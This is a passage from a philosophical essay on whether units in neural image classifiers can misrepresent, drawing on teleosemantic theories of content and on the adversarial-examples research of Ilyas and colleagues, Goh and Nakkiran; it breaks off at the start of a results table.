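The correlation between the unit's activity and dogs doesn't explain how the unit can be wrong, though it is the obvious source of the dog label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a crude causal theory on which a state represents cats if and only if its cause is always the presence of a cat. Suppose that one night a small fox makes Joan think there is a cat outside. On this theory, the fox is one of the causes that fix the content, so her thought means "a cat or a small fox" and is true. Any apparent error becomes a correct representation in the same way, which Fodor called the disjunction problem. Applied to the classifier, the theory gives the label "dog or altered cat", so an altered cat that activates the unit is not an error.

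Dretske tried to build content from a stricter relation, indication. In his early work, a state indicates a condition only if the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) describes a dilemma for theories that use indication to determine what a learner's states represent. If the correlation must be perfect during learning, hardly any state qualifies, because learners make mistakes while they learn. If a weaker correlation is enough, a state indicates many properties to different degrees, and the theory doesn't determine which of them it represents.

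Both problems arise with the averaging unit. In the first world, a dog is present 99.87% of the time when the unit is active, so "dog" fails the strict test. "The average of the weak values is above zero" passes, but it only restates the unit's function. If we relax the test to 90%, "dog" passes, but so does "the strong cue is +1", which is true about 94.9% of the time when the unit is active, even though the unit doesn't use the strong cue.

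Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise the same problem for current research. Some researchers have found that large networks of different designs arrange the same inputs in increasingly similar ways, and have concluded that the networks are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren reply that these comparisons show that the networks share an arrangement, but not what any state in it represents or which activations are errors. The same caution applies when adversarial examples transfer between networks. If an altered image of a cat activates the "dog" units of five networks, the units may all be mistakenly detecting a dog or correctly detecting a pattern that the alteration added.

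### How training could give a unit a job

Teleosemantic theories, including Dretske's later work, hold that what a state represents depends on its function as well as on what it correlates with. A heart has the proper function of pumping blood because pumping helped the owners of past hearts survive. Hearts also thump, but the noise did not help, so thumping is not their function. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping but fails to perform it. If a state can likewise have the function of representing dogs, misrepresentation is a kind of malfunction.

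Processes other than natural selection can also supply such functions. Dretske appealed to conditioning and Papineau to learning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Garson argues that it is enough for a process to retain some variants and not others, even if nothing reproduces.

Training a network is at least a good candidate. Take a unit connected only to the weak values, with all its weights near zero. For each training picture, the algorithm compares the network's answer with the label and changes each weight by an amount roughly proportional to the label (+1 or −1) times the input value. A single step is mostly noise, but over many pictures label times value averages +0.03 for each of the 10,000 inputs, so the weights rise together until the unit computes something close to the average of its inputs. The weight connecting the unit to the "dog" score also grows, because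 the unit's activation nearly always has the same sign as the label.

In Dretske's terms, today's picture is the triggering cause of the answer "dog". The past agreement between the unit's activity and dogs is the structuring cause, which explains why this unit feeds the "dog" score. The intrinsic function does not explain this connection, because an identical unit in the second world feeds a "grass" score. The explanation also does not require the network to have a mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière say in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a system can have internal states with representational content without understanding language or being conscious.

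A standard that comes from history has a consequence that many philosophers find hard to believe. Davidson imagined a freak collision of particles that produces an exact replica of him. On standard teleosemantic theories, the replica's brain states stand for nothing, because they have no history of selection. The same would be true of a network whose random starting weights happened to match those of a trained classifier. Shea's theory is less strict. As Landau and Keren explain, he lets a new system's states acquire content once the system learns from feedback and settles into stable patterns of success. He also allows functions that come from design, which would cover the curve detector whose weights Olah and colleagues set by hand.

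Even a perfect record of what activates a unit would not be enough for interpretability researchers to determine what it represents. They would also have to find out what training had optimised the unit for, as *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* concludes.

### Fly, food, or small dark moving thing

There may be no single answer to what training optimised a unit for. The standard example is a frog that darts out its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving. Fodor supposed, for the sake of argument, that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small, dark and moving, and everything small, dark and moving is a fly. Selection for snapping at flies was then equally selection for snapping at small, dark, moving things. We could say that the detector's function is to detect flies, or food, or small, dark, moving things. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake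 if the detector stands for flies, but not if it stands for small, dark, moving things.

Dretske found the same difficulty in bacteria. Some carry tiny magnets that steer them along the Earth's magnetic field, down into mud and away from harmful levels of oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate where oxygen is low, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did perfectly.

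The averaging unit meets Fodor's condition. In the first world's training data, the weak values centre on +0.03 when a picture contains a dog and on −0.03 when it doesn't. Call a centre of +0.03 "the weak shift". Any weight change that improved the unit's agreement with dogs improved its agreement with the weak shift equally, so no training statistic can settle which of the two the unit stands for. The two no longer coincide when an attacker shifts the weak values against the label, for example by raising them in pictures without a dog so that the unit is nearly always active. These activations are all errors if the unit stands for dogs, but if it stands for the weak shift, the unit is as accurate as before and the adversarial examples have not fooled it.

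### What drives the response, and what makes its use succeed

Teleosemantic theories can break the tie, but they reach opposite answers. On Karen Neander's theory, a sensory state represents the property that the system has the function of responding to, and selection can only have favoured a sensitivity that past systems had. A frog's eye is not sensitive to whether something is nutritious or is a fly, so the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving. The averaging unit responds to dogs only through the weak values, which suggests that it represents the weak shift.

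Neander adds a condition to keep content from being merely the light on the retina. If a system responds to a nearer cause as a means of responding to a more distant one, the more distant one is the content. In a real photograph, if the faint pattern in the pixels comes from the way a dog's coat reflects light, the unit might represent that feature of the coat. An attacker who faked the pattern in the file would then cause an error after all, though it would be an error about the coat rather than about whether a dog is present.

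On Ruth Millikan's theory, a representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and its content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to succeed in the way that past consumers did. Beavers dive when another beaver splashes its tail, and diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash means danger, even if many splashes are false alarms. The frog's tongue-darting system succeeds when it catches food, so the signal that triggers it means "frog food". Papineau's *Teleosemantics* likewise identifies a signal's truth condition with the circumstance in which the consumer's behaviour is appropriate. In a classifier, the later layers are the consumers. Raising the "dog" score in response to the unit reduced the training error only if the label was "dog", so the unit stands for dogs.

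Shea's account gives a similar result. For him, content depends on outcomes that a system produces in response to many different inputs and that a process such as learning has stabilised. Correct labelling is such an outcome, because the network correctly labels thousands of different photographs and training preserved whatever led it to do so.

The table compares the two labels in five situations.

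| Situation | Unit stands for the weak shift | Unit stands for dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, unaltered picture, unit active | Correct | Correct |
| No dog, attacker raised the weak values by 0.06, unit active | Correct | Error |
| Dog, attacker lowered the weak values by 0.06, unit inactive | Correct | Error |
| No dog, unaltered picture, weak values high by chance, unit active | Error | Error |
| No dog, unaltered picture, a corrupted weight makes the unit active | Error | Error |

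Neander's theory therefore allows for error. Neander would count it as misrepresentation when a frog with a damaged thalamus snaps at an experimenter's hand. But under her theory the adversarial cases, which were the reason for wanting a standard, are not errors. The attacker has caused a mistake about dogs only under a theory in which what a unit represents depends on how its output is used.

The best-known objection to such theories works like an adversarial example. Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation makes some of them enter a state, B, in response to red. They enjoy B, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, B means that there are no snorf about. Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag among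 a crowd of snorf, these kimu would eagerly join them. They may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. He concludes that B represents red.

Price defends Millikan by arguing that wanting to avoid snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red. That defence is of little use for a classifier, whose only behaviour is the scores it gives. The objection is also harder to dismiss when a shortcut is involved. One classifier of wolves and huskies learned to answer "wolf" when there was snow in the picture. If content comes from use, the value behind that answer stands for wolves and is wrong about every husky in the snow, even though nothing about a wolf's body ever affected it. Angela Mendelovici has argued that teleosemantic theories cannot allow this sort of systematic error. *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics* (2014) replies that they can accommodate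 most cases, and the wolf classifier supports that reply if content comes from use. Even then, "wolf" may not be a helpful name for the value.

Another objection is that determining content by use makes it too specific. A frog benefits from eating a fly only if the fly carries no disease and no crow is nearby, so perhaps its signal means "healthy food, no crow nearby". Likewise, the unit would stand for "a dog in a picture that nobody has altered", and its failure to respond to an altered picture of a dog would no longer be an error. Millikan replies that a state can have such a specific content only if its producer is sensitive to something that carries the extra information. The weak values carry information about dogs but not about whether someone has edited the file, so by her test the unit can stand for "dog" but not for the longer label.

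### Dogs, or pictures that people call dogs

A theory based on use also depends on how we describe the use, and it doesn't always favour the familiar label. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a consumer-based theory like Millikan's to Word2Vec, an algorithm that turns each word into a list of numbers. It learns these lists by training on which words occur near which others in a body of text. Mallory concludes that each list describes the contexts in which its word appears, so the list for "dog" is about the contexts of the word "dog" and not about dogs.

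The same reasoning raises a problem for the image classifier. Training rewarded the network for matching the labels people had attached to pictures, so perhaps the unit stands for pictures that people would label "dog". If careless annotators had labelled every wolf a dog, training would have rewarded the unit for responding to wolves too, and the later layers would have succeeded by relying on it. Someone who keeps the label "dog" can answer that the annotators meant dogs, and that the network inherited their error when they mislabelled wolves. This answer depends on human intentions, and it is disputed how far the intentions behind an artefact settle its function. Mallory discusses this question in a lecture on the same work.

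Landau and Keren suggest that it may make no sense to ask what a state represents apart from a particular task. They recommend using mechanistic interpretability to find out which parts of a network use which others. This makes the theories easier to apply, but it may also give a single unit several labels. For example, a unit that feeds the scores for "dog", "wolf" and "sledge" has three consumers, and each succeeds under a different condition.

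### Buckner's forward-looking theory

In all these theories, the standard comes from a system's past. One commenter on the dialogue would rather base it on predictions. On this view, someone who takes a cow for a horse at night is wrong if they expect a torch to show a horse. Buckner's theory develops a related idea, that content depends on how a system would correct itself.

Buckner's model constantly predicts its own incoming signals. If it mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck, it predicts quacking and feathers. Their absence is evidence of an error, even if no one supplies the right answer. The model then revises the mix of features that activates its "duck" state, and revisions that reduce later surprises tend to last. The state represents whatever property in its environment this process makes it systematically likely to indicate better, "if it is revised at all". When Buckner's three-year-old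 daughter saw a tiger and called it a big kitty, her state already meant "cat", because further experience would have led her to tell cats from tigers.

An experiment with ravens shows how this can lead to a prediction. Ravens guard their food stores more carefully when a competitor is watching, but sceptics said they might only be reacting to the direction of the competitor's gaze. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner taught ravens to spy on others' stores through a peephole. When the birds later stored food beside an open peephole, they behaved as if a competitor were watching, though they could see none. If their state had been about gaze direction, they should not have used the peephole as a sign of it.

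The frog cannot revise in this way. Fodor remarked that frogs are "prepared to go on going for bee-bees forever", and Buckner concludes that their state lacks this more ambitious kind of content, though it may have a simpler kind. Classifiers trained on labels don't fit his model either. He sets that form of learning aside because an outside oracle, the label, supplies what a theory of content should explain. A network that learns by predicting its own input would fit better. We can still ask what the theory implies for the averaging unit if we count the labels as evidence of error.

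Engineers often stop changing a classifier's weights once they deploy it. The clause "if it is revised at all" doesn't protect the label "dog" for such a network. Revision would still bring the unit closer to dogs, but Buckner says that an agent constitutionally incapable of improving, even when it has strong evidence of its mistakes, should get no content beyond its best discriminations. A frozen network will fail on the same altered picture every time, and its best discrimination is of the weak shift. An engineer could therefore change what the unit represents by switching off training, without altering a single weight. We could avoid this result by counting the training procedure as part of the system, which would make a frozen network more like a sleeping animal than a frog. Buckner doesn't say which comparison is right for machines whose makers decide whether they learn.

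Now suppose the engineers retrain the network on attacked pictures with correct labels and let the unit use the strong cue. The weak values become useless because the attacker can push them against any weights the unit gives them, so the unit learns to follow the strong cue. It then indicates dogs better in attacked pictures (95% right, up from 0.13%) but worse in ordinary ones (95%, down from 99.87%). Its overall accuracy improves only if more than about 4.9% of the pictures are attacked. Buckner's definition refers to an environment, so whether the old unit was learning to indicate dogs better depends on how common attacks are in that environment.

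The result of retraining also depends on who supplies the labels. If the engineers were about to retrain the unit on labels for grass, its likeliest revision would make it detect grass, so on this account it would already stand for grass today. Buckner allows that a state can change its content or split in two as it learns, and he welcomes questions about such cases. But for a classifier the answer depends on the engineers' plans, and this is the problem with oracles that led him to set labelled training aside.

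The theory does make the dog label useful for some predictions. Someone who calls the old unit a dog detector can predict that, after correction, it will pick up the strong cue it used to ignore, just as the ravens picked up the peephole. That prediction doesn't follow from the unit's current function. But it depends on the assumption that the new labels will be about dogs. An engineer with the old weights, the new labels, the pictures and the training algorithm could calculate the same change without deciding what the unit had represented.

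## The case for relabelling the unit with a different property of the world

Cappelen and Dever suggested that their StopSignDetector might have been detecting some structural property S all along, in which case it never made a mistake. The same could be true of a "dog" unit. If an altered photograph of a cat activates it, "dog" may be the wrong label, but a label naming another property of the world could still be right. The altered cat may share some other property with the dog photographs, such as a fur texture or a faint pattern of pixels.

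Researchers who study animals reason in this way. Geirhos and colleagues report an anecdote about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, which was surprising because rats have very poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. "Discriminates colours" was therefore wrong and "discriminates the smells of paints" was better, but both descriptions are about the walls of the maze, so the failure of the first gave the experimenters no reason to stop mentioning the maze. Likewise, if a classifier recognises cows on grass and misses them on a beach, the natural response is to replace "cow" with "grass".

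### Why a more specific label is not an intrinsic one

As the carpet example showed, "fur texture" is still a relational label. The label "this pixel pattern, common in dog photographs" is a harder case because it sounds like a description of the input alone. Its first part, "this pixel pattern", can be a condition on pixel values, which would apply equally to an identical network anywhere. But "common in dog photographs" is a fact about a population of photographs. For the averaging unit, the corresponding parts are "the weak values average more than zero" and "as they nearly always do when there is a dog". A copy of the unit in the second world, where the weak values follow grass, still fits the first part but not the second.

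The condition on pixel values determines which inputs activate the unit, while the fact about photographs explains why training produced a unit with that function and why its activity was ever evidence of a dog. Without the fact about photographs, the label is an intrinsic description, so relabelling differs from describing the function only if the label includes that fact. Egan would keep the fact too, but as a separate statement about the environment. She and the relabeller could therefore agree on everything that is true of the unit and its surroundings, and disagree only about what belongs in the unit's description.

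### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give definitions that separate the function from the facts about the photographs. They consider inputs x with labels y, which are +1 or −1, drawn from a distribution D. A feature f is any function that takes an input and returns a number, shifted and scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over D. It is useful if, for some ρ > 0,

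E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over D. In words, the feature's value tends to have the same sign as the label.

To define robustness, they let an attacker make the worst change δ from a set Δ(x) of allowed changes to each input. A useful feature is robustly useful if, for some γ > 0,

E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test by a clear margin and fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. In this framework, a classifier computes a weighted sum of its features, adds a constant, and outputs the sign of the total.

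The strong cue in the running example is +1 or −1 equally often, so it needs no scaling. It matches the label 95% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. An attacker who can change every input by up to 0.06 pushes the cue 0.06 towards the wrong sign, which lowers its usefulness to 0.84. The average of the weak values does need scaling. It centres on +0.03 or −0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.01 around each centre, so its overall variance is 0.03² + 0.01² = 0.001 and its overall standard deviation is about 0.0316. Its usefulness is 0.03 / 0.0316, or about 0.95. The same attacker can lower the mean of y times the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which changes its usefulness to about −0.95.

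Apart from the scaling, a feature in this sense is the same as a unit's intrinsic function. Ilyas and colleagues treat the activations in a network's second-to-last layer as the features the network uses. A feature's usefulness depends on D. In the second world, the average has a usefulness of 0 for dogs and 0.95 for grass.

Robustness also depends on which changes are allowed. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) applies the same definitions to units in the second-to-last layer and limits the total size of a change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the inputs. If the limit is 1, the attacker can change the strong cue by 1 or change each of the 10,000 weak values by 0.01.

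| Function | Unaltered inputs | Each input may change by up to 0.06 | Total change of up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cue | 0.90 | 0.84 | −0.10 |
| Average of the weak values | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0.63 |

Under the second limit, the average is the robust feature and the strong cue is the non-robust one. Nothing in the network or the data makes one limit the right one. People choose a limit to approximate the changes they would overlook, which is why Ilyas and colleagues say that these features are non-robust "under a human-selected notion of similarity". Whether a unit responds to a non-robust feature therefore depends on both the population of pictures and what people count as a small change.

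These definitions let the relabeller say truthfully that this function goes with dogs in pictures like these, but they don't guarantee that a single property lies behind it. Suppose the input also contains 10,000 values unrelated to dogs. We scale their average to a standard deviation of 1, add it to the strong cue, and divide by √2 to restore a variance of 1. The result has a usefulness of 0.90 / √2, or about 0.64. If each input value may change by 0.06, the scaled average alone can move by 6, and the score drops to about −3.65. By the definition this is a useful, non-robust feature, although all of its usefulness comes from the strong cue and nearly all of its fragility from the irrelevant values. Gabriel Goh pointed out that the definitions allow such mixtures. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept the point, though they say their experiments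 rule out mixtures as the explanation of their own results.

### Four classes of decision rule

Replacement labels are often easier to find for shortcuts, because a familiar word already exists. Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by how far they succeed beyond the training data. The table applies their classes to the stars and moons, where the stars are larger and location predicts category.

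| Class of rule | Training data | New data from the same population | Out-of-distribution data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | Fails | Fails | Fails | Answer "star" if any pixel is white |
| Overfitting | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Memorise the training pictures |
| Shortcut | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Go by location, or count white pixels |
| Intended | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Go by shape |

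How a rule fails can show which property it uses. If its accuracy drops to chance when stars and moons appear anywhere, "location" is a better label than "star". If its accuracy drops when the sizes vary, the rule was probably counting pixels.

A rule's class also depends on which out-of-distribution data we consider. Varying the sizes makes the pixel-counting rule fail but not the rule that uses location. In the running example, the averaging rule is a shortcut if the weak values change sides. If a new population instead reversed the strong cue and left the weak values alone, the rule that follows the strong cue would be the shortcut. The intended rule need not be the one people use. Geirhos and colleagues mention medicine as an area where we may want a network to do better than people, and there the network's intended rule could use a pattern that doctors overlook.

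Relabelling a unit after finding a shortcut doesn't always produce a relational label. "White pixels at the top right or bottom left" is a condition on the input, so unlike "grass", it would be true of an identical network in any environment.

### Green, grue and the weak shift

The weak shift, which is the slight rise in all 10,000 weak values when there is a dog, may seem less like a genuine property than a set of numbers that happens to go with dogs in one dataset. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects this sort of doubt to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green before some future time t, or blue after it. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the first implies that emeralds will be green after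 t, and the second implies that they will be blue. Everybody expects green ones, and Goodman asked what justifies that expectation.

Whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words we start with, so the mention of a time doesn't explain why "grue" is suspicious. If we start with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which means blue before t or green after it, then "green" has to be defined as "grue before t and bleen afterwards". Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our habits of classification, which may be an accident of history. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) notes that learning theorists answer him with Occam's razor, the rule of choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits. That doesn't obviously help, because which hypothesis is simpler also depends on the vocabulary we start with.

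"Dog" and "weak shift" are related in much the same way. Suppose an attacker shifts the weak values by 0.06 against the label in every picture made after t. Someone who starts from dogs will find the weak shift strange, because it means "dog" before t and "no dog" afterwards, while someone who starts from the weak shift will find dogs strange, because they go with the shift before t and with its absence afterwards. Nobody can tell from data collected before t which of them is right. Ilyas and colleagues similarly argue that training rewards a feature only for its usefulness, so a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature".

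The philosopher W. V. Quine defended our preference for green by arguing that properties strike us as natural because tracking them helped our ancestors survive, which gives us some reason to trust them. By that standard, non-robust features are unnatural, since they change a network's answer without changing ours. But Buckner points out that Quine's argument doesn't show that unnatural properties are bad subjects for science. Quine expected mature sciences to abandon the "muddy old notion of kind or similarity" bit by bit and to keep whatever made for successful theories. Buckner's own example is the mating displays of birds. Some birds have four kinds of colour-detecting cell where most people have three, so plumage that looks dull to us may contain contrasts that are striking to them, and we would not call those contrasts unreal.

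The case for relabelling seems right as far as it goes. A property is no less real because people can't see it, and we should judge a label by whether it holds up in new cases. Goh's mixtures do badly on that test, and Buckner compares them to grue, because a more reliable feature could always replace them. Relabelling also requires a pattern in the world to name. Buckner allows that some non-robust features may be artefacts of the network's own processing, like lens flare in a photograph. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes altered inputs that don't use them.

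### When there is no word for the property

If a unit responds to something that nobody has noticed, there may be no word to put in place of "dog". People can invent one, as they did with "weak shift", so this isn't a serious problem in itself. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, recalls that Balmer and Rydberg found formulas for the lines in an atomic spectrum without the concepts that Niels Bohr later used in his model of the atom. People worked out later what the formulas reflected, and Bohr said that Rydberg's had been a major influence on him.

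But a new label is informative only if we can check for the property without running the network. If we defined "flim" as whatever activates unit 512, the label "flim detector" would never be wrong, but it would be useless, because we could only find out whether a picture contained flim by running the network. Boge describes a network called SciNet that learned to predict the later positions of a pendulum from simulated data. Its narrowest layer had three units. The activation of one followed the damping constant in the physicists' equation, another followed the spring constant, and the third was barely active. The simulation supplied the true values of both constants, so the researchers could check the labels independently.

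They could do so because physicists already had the two concepts. Boge is more concerned about networks that succeed on huge, poorly understood data sets by using features for which nobody has a concept. He calls this the Actually Smart Hans Problem, after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer.

Ilyas and colleagues go further, arguing that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, we can't expect an explanation of it to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. They add that methods which build in expectations about what an explanation should look like will hide such features. If so, a researcher who uses a method that favours natural-looking pictures may label a unit "fur texture" even when a faint pattern accounts for most of its response. The averaging unit shows that their conclusion isn't true in general, because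 "the weak values are slightly high on average" is both faithful and easy to understand. Most units in a large classifier have no such short description, but in Buckner's view ease of understanding is only one virtue of an explanation, alongside precision and accuracy, so an unfamiliar label can still be worth having.

### Relabelling until only the function is left

If one failure is a good reason to replace the label "dog", a failure of the new label seems to be a good reason to replace that too. Suppose we have relabelled the averaging unit as a detector of the weak shift. An attacker now takes a picture without a dog and raises a single weak value by 600. The average rises by 0.06 and the unit becomes active, but the other 9,999 values are as low as before, so the weak shift is absent. We could relabel the unit again, as a detector of weak values that add up to more than zero. No attack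 can defeat that label, because it is an intrinsic description, which only restates the function the unit computes.

This is a problem for a relational label that must hold for every possible input, but it matters less if the label only has to hold within a stated range. If no weak value may change by more than 0.06, an attacker can activate the unit in a typical picture without a dog only by raising at least half of the weak values, which is close to what "weak shift" was supposed to mean. Where relabelling stops then depends on which changes we allow, the same human choice that robustness depends on.

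Someone who accepts a limited range could also return to the label "dog". Boge defines a functional concept proxy as something in a network that plays the same causal role as a concept in one set of tasks but not in some others. The averaging unit would be a proxy for the concept of a dog on unaltered pictures from the first world. This avoids the regress, but it doesn't indicate what will go wrong outside the range.

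A new label is more than an ad hoc fix if it also fits cases that nobody used to choose it. Someone who replaces "cow" with "grass" because the classifier missed cows on a beach should also expect it to report cows in empty fields. Geirhos and colleagues report a similar mistake, in which a network may describe a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep. The label "a dog, or someone has raised the weak values" is only a fix for one attack.

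Boge thinks relabelling can become too strange to be worthwhile. In a 2018 study by Bau and colleagues, certain units in an image-generating network caused flaws in the pictures, such as greyish-violet smudges. One could say that the network had learned the concept of a greyish-violet smudge, or that networks fooled by adversarial examples have alien concepts. Boge regards both claims as a stretch, because correlations between patterns of pixels explain the behaviour equally well. But he is objecting to the claim that networks have concepts, and he thinks having a concept requires links to other meaningful concepts. A relabeller doesn't have to say that networks have concepts. Boge's own explanation isn't intrinsic to the network either, because patterns of pixels are correlated only within some population of pictures. An identical network in the second world would therefore need a different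 explanation of the same kind.

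## Whether adversarial perturbations reveal patterns in the world or faults inside the network

Relabelling a unit works only if there is something in the world for the new label to name. Suppose a small change to a photograph of a cat, called a perturbation, activates a classifier's "dog" unit. The perturbation may have added a faint pattern that ordinary photographs of dogs also contain. The unit's new label can then name that pattern, as "weak shift" does for the averaging unit. But the perturbation may instead have worked because of an accident inside the network, such as a weight that training never corrected. In that case the unit wasn't tracking any property of the world when it became active, and only its intrinsic function describes what happened.

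Adversarial perturbations can reveal both a pattern in the world and a fault inside the network in the same unit. Suppose the averaging unit also gives a weight of 1 to an extra input that is 0 in every picture from the first world. Training changes each weight roughly in proportion to its input, so this weight stays at 1. An attacker can now raise the activation by 0.06 by adding 0.06 either to all 10,000 weak values or to the extra input alone. The activation is the same in both cases, although only the weak values are correlated with dogs. Someone could add the extra input to the unit's label, but "this input is above zero" is an intrinsic description.

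Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on altered pictures and tested them on ordinary ones to find out whether the perturbations in real attacks reveal patterns in the world or faults inside the network.

### Training on altered pictures with the wrong labels

They first trained a classifier in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten categories. They then altered every training picture until this classifier put it in a chosen wrong category, and relabelled the picture with that category. The total size of each change was at most 0.5, or about 0.009 per input value if spread evenly, on a scale from 0 to 1. To a person, the result looks like the original collection with the wrong labels. Finally, they trained a new classifier on it from scratch and tested the new classifier on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

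In one version they chose the wrong category at random. In the other they always chose the next category on the list, so every deer got the label "dog" and every dog got the label "frog". A network that learned from what people can see in these pictures would call dogs frogs and score close to zero on the test.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine animal groups from ImageNet |
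|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, next category's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so both networks had learned a good deal about ordinary pictures from data that looks mislabelled. On a separately collected set of test pictures, the network trained on random labels scored 55% and the one trained on next-category labels scored 44%, so the result isn't specific to one test set.

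The equivalent for the averaging unit is to shift the weak values by 0.06 against the label in every input and then swap all the labels. The strong cue now matches the new label only 5% of the time, but the weak values match it as well as they matched the old one. A classifier that learns from this data to average the weak values is right 99.87% of the time on ordinary inputs. If the attacker had changed only the extra input, the new classifier would learn nothing useful from it, because that input is always 0 in ordinary pictures, and it would learn the swapped labels from everything else in the data.

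The network trained on next-category labels learned something from the visible objects in its training pictures. It gave the next category, as those objects would have trained it to do, on 16.2% of ordinary test pictures. It gave the correct category on 43.7%, so it learned more from the perturbations than from the objects. Ilyas and colleagues also built the next-category data with a classifier that they had trained to resist perturbations. Small changes seldom alter such a classifier's answer, so they should add little that correlates with the new label. A network trained on these pictures gave the correct category on only 5.8% of ordinary pictures and the next category on 65.5%.

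### Training on pictures without the fragile patterns

The other experiment removes the non-robust features and leaves the labels correct. It requires a robust network, which Ilyas and colleagues produced by adversarial training. At each step, the algorithm searches for the worst allowed change to a picture, then trains the network to give the correct answer anyway. For each training picture, they took another picture at random and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations as the training picture in the robust network's second-to-last layer. The rebuilt picture keeps the properties of the training picture that the robust network uses. Its other properties come from the random picture, so they have no connection with the label. They then trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures without adversarial training.

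| How the network was trained, on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary pictures | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original pictures, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Pictures rebuilt from a robust network, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Pictures rebuilt from an ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

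The last row is the control. Rebuilding the pictures with an ordinary network gives almost no protection, so rebuilding does not itself make a network robust. The third row shows that ordinary training on the right pictures can produce a fairly robust network, so the training method is not the only cause of fragility.

This is weaker evidence for patterns in the world than the experiment with wrong labels. The procedure removes whatever one robust network ignores, which might include both useful patterns, like the weak values, and irrelevant detail that a network could overfit. Only the experiment with wrong labels tests whether the perturbations themselves carry information about ordinary pictures.

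### Leakage and copying

Assigning labels at random does not completely remove the link between the label and the strong cue. In the running example, the strong cue is +1 or −1, and a random label matches it half the time. But an attacker who pushes every input 0.06 towards the new label also pushes the strong cue, to 1.06 or −0.94 for the label "dog" and to 0.94 or −1.06 for "no dog". The cue is now slightly higher on average when the label is "dog", and a network could learn from this small difference to use the cue correctly. Its success on ordinary pictures would then be partly due to a robust feature.

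Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect by taking ten features from a simple classifier trained to resist attacks and using only those features to train on the randomly relabelled pictures. The resulting classifier scored 23.5% on ordinary pictures. That is a lower bound, because better robust features might leak more. Goh compares it with a total of 88%, which is close to the figure for the ImageNet groups. Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for CIFAR-10, the dataset Goh used, so leakage could explain a larger share than Goh's comparison suggests. With the next-category labels, the same method scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, because the strong cue points firmly to the wrong category and a push of 0.06 cannot reverse it. The next-category experiment is therefore the more reliable one, and Ilyas and colleagues designed it partly to rule out leakage.

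In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Eric Wallace objects that the new network may only be copying the old one, which researchers call distillation. The classifier that guided the perturbations had learned from correct labels, so the perturbations could pass on its knowledge. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the new network has a different architecture, so it can't be copying weights. The new network learns to use the same features as the old one, and these would be useless on ordinary pictures unless they went with the correct categories there. They compare the experiment to training a new network on the answers of a mediocre classifier that labels anything on a green background a frog. From those answers, including a horse on grass labelled "frog", the new network will learn to associate green with frogs, and it will often be right about ordinary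 frogs.

The reply shows that the features are useful, but not where the pattern comes from. Green is a property of the background, and anyone can check for it with a camera. Nobody has an independent check of this kind for most of the patterns in perturbations, so the two networks might be processing photographs in the same peculiar way rather than detecting patterns in the world.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

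Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, tried to build perturbations that exploit only accidental quirks of one network. Nakkiran trained the network to be attacked and ten others of the same design, each from different random starting weights. The usual search changes a picture step by step to move the attacked network towards the wrong category. At each step, Nakkiran's search also changed the picture so that the other ten networks favoured the correct category, which steered the search away from any pattern that all the networks use. Nakkiran then tested whether the perturbations worked on a further network that had played no part in the search. Nakkiran also repeated the experiment with next-category labels.

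| Type of perturbation | Fools the attacked network | Fools a fresh network | New network gives the correct category on ordinary pictures | New network gives the next category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
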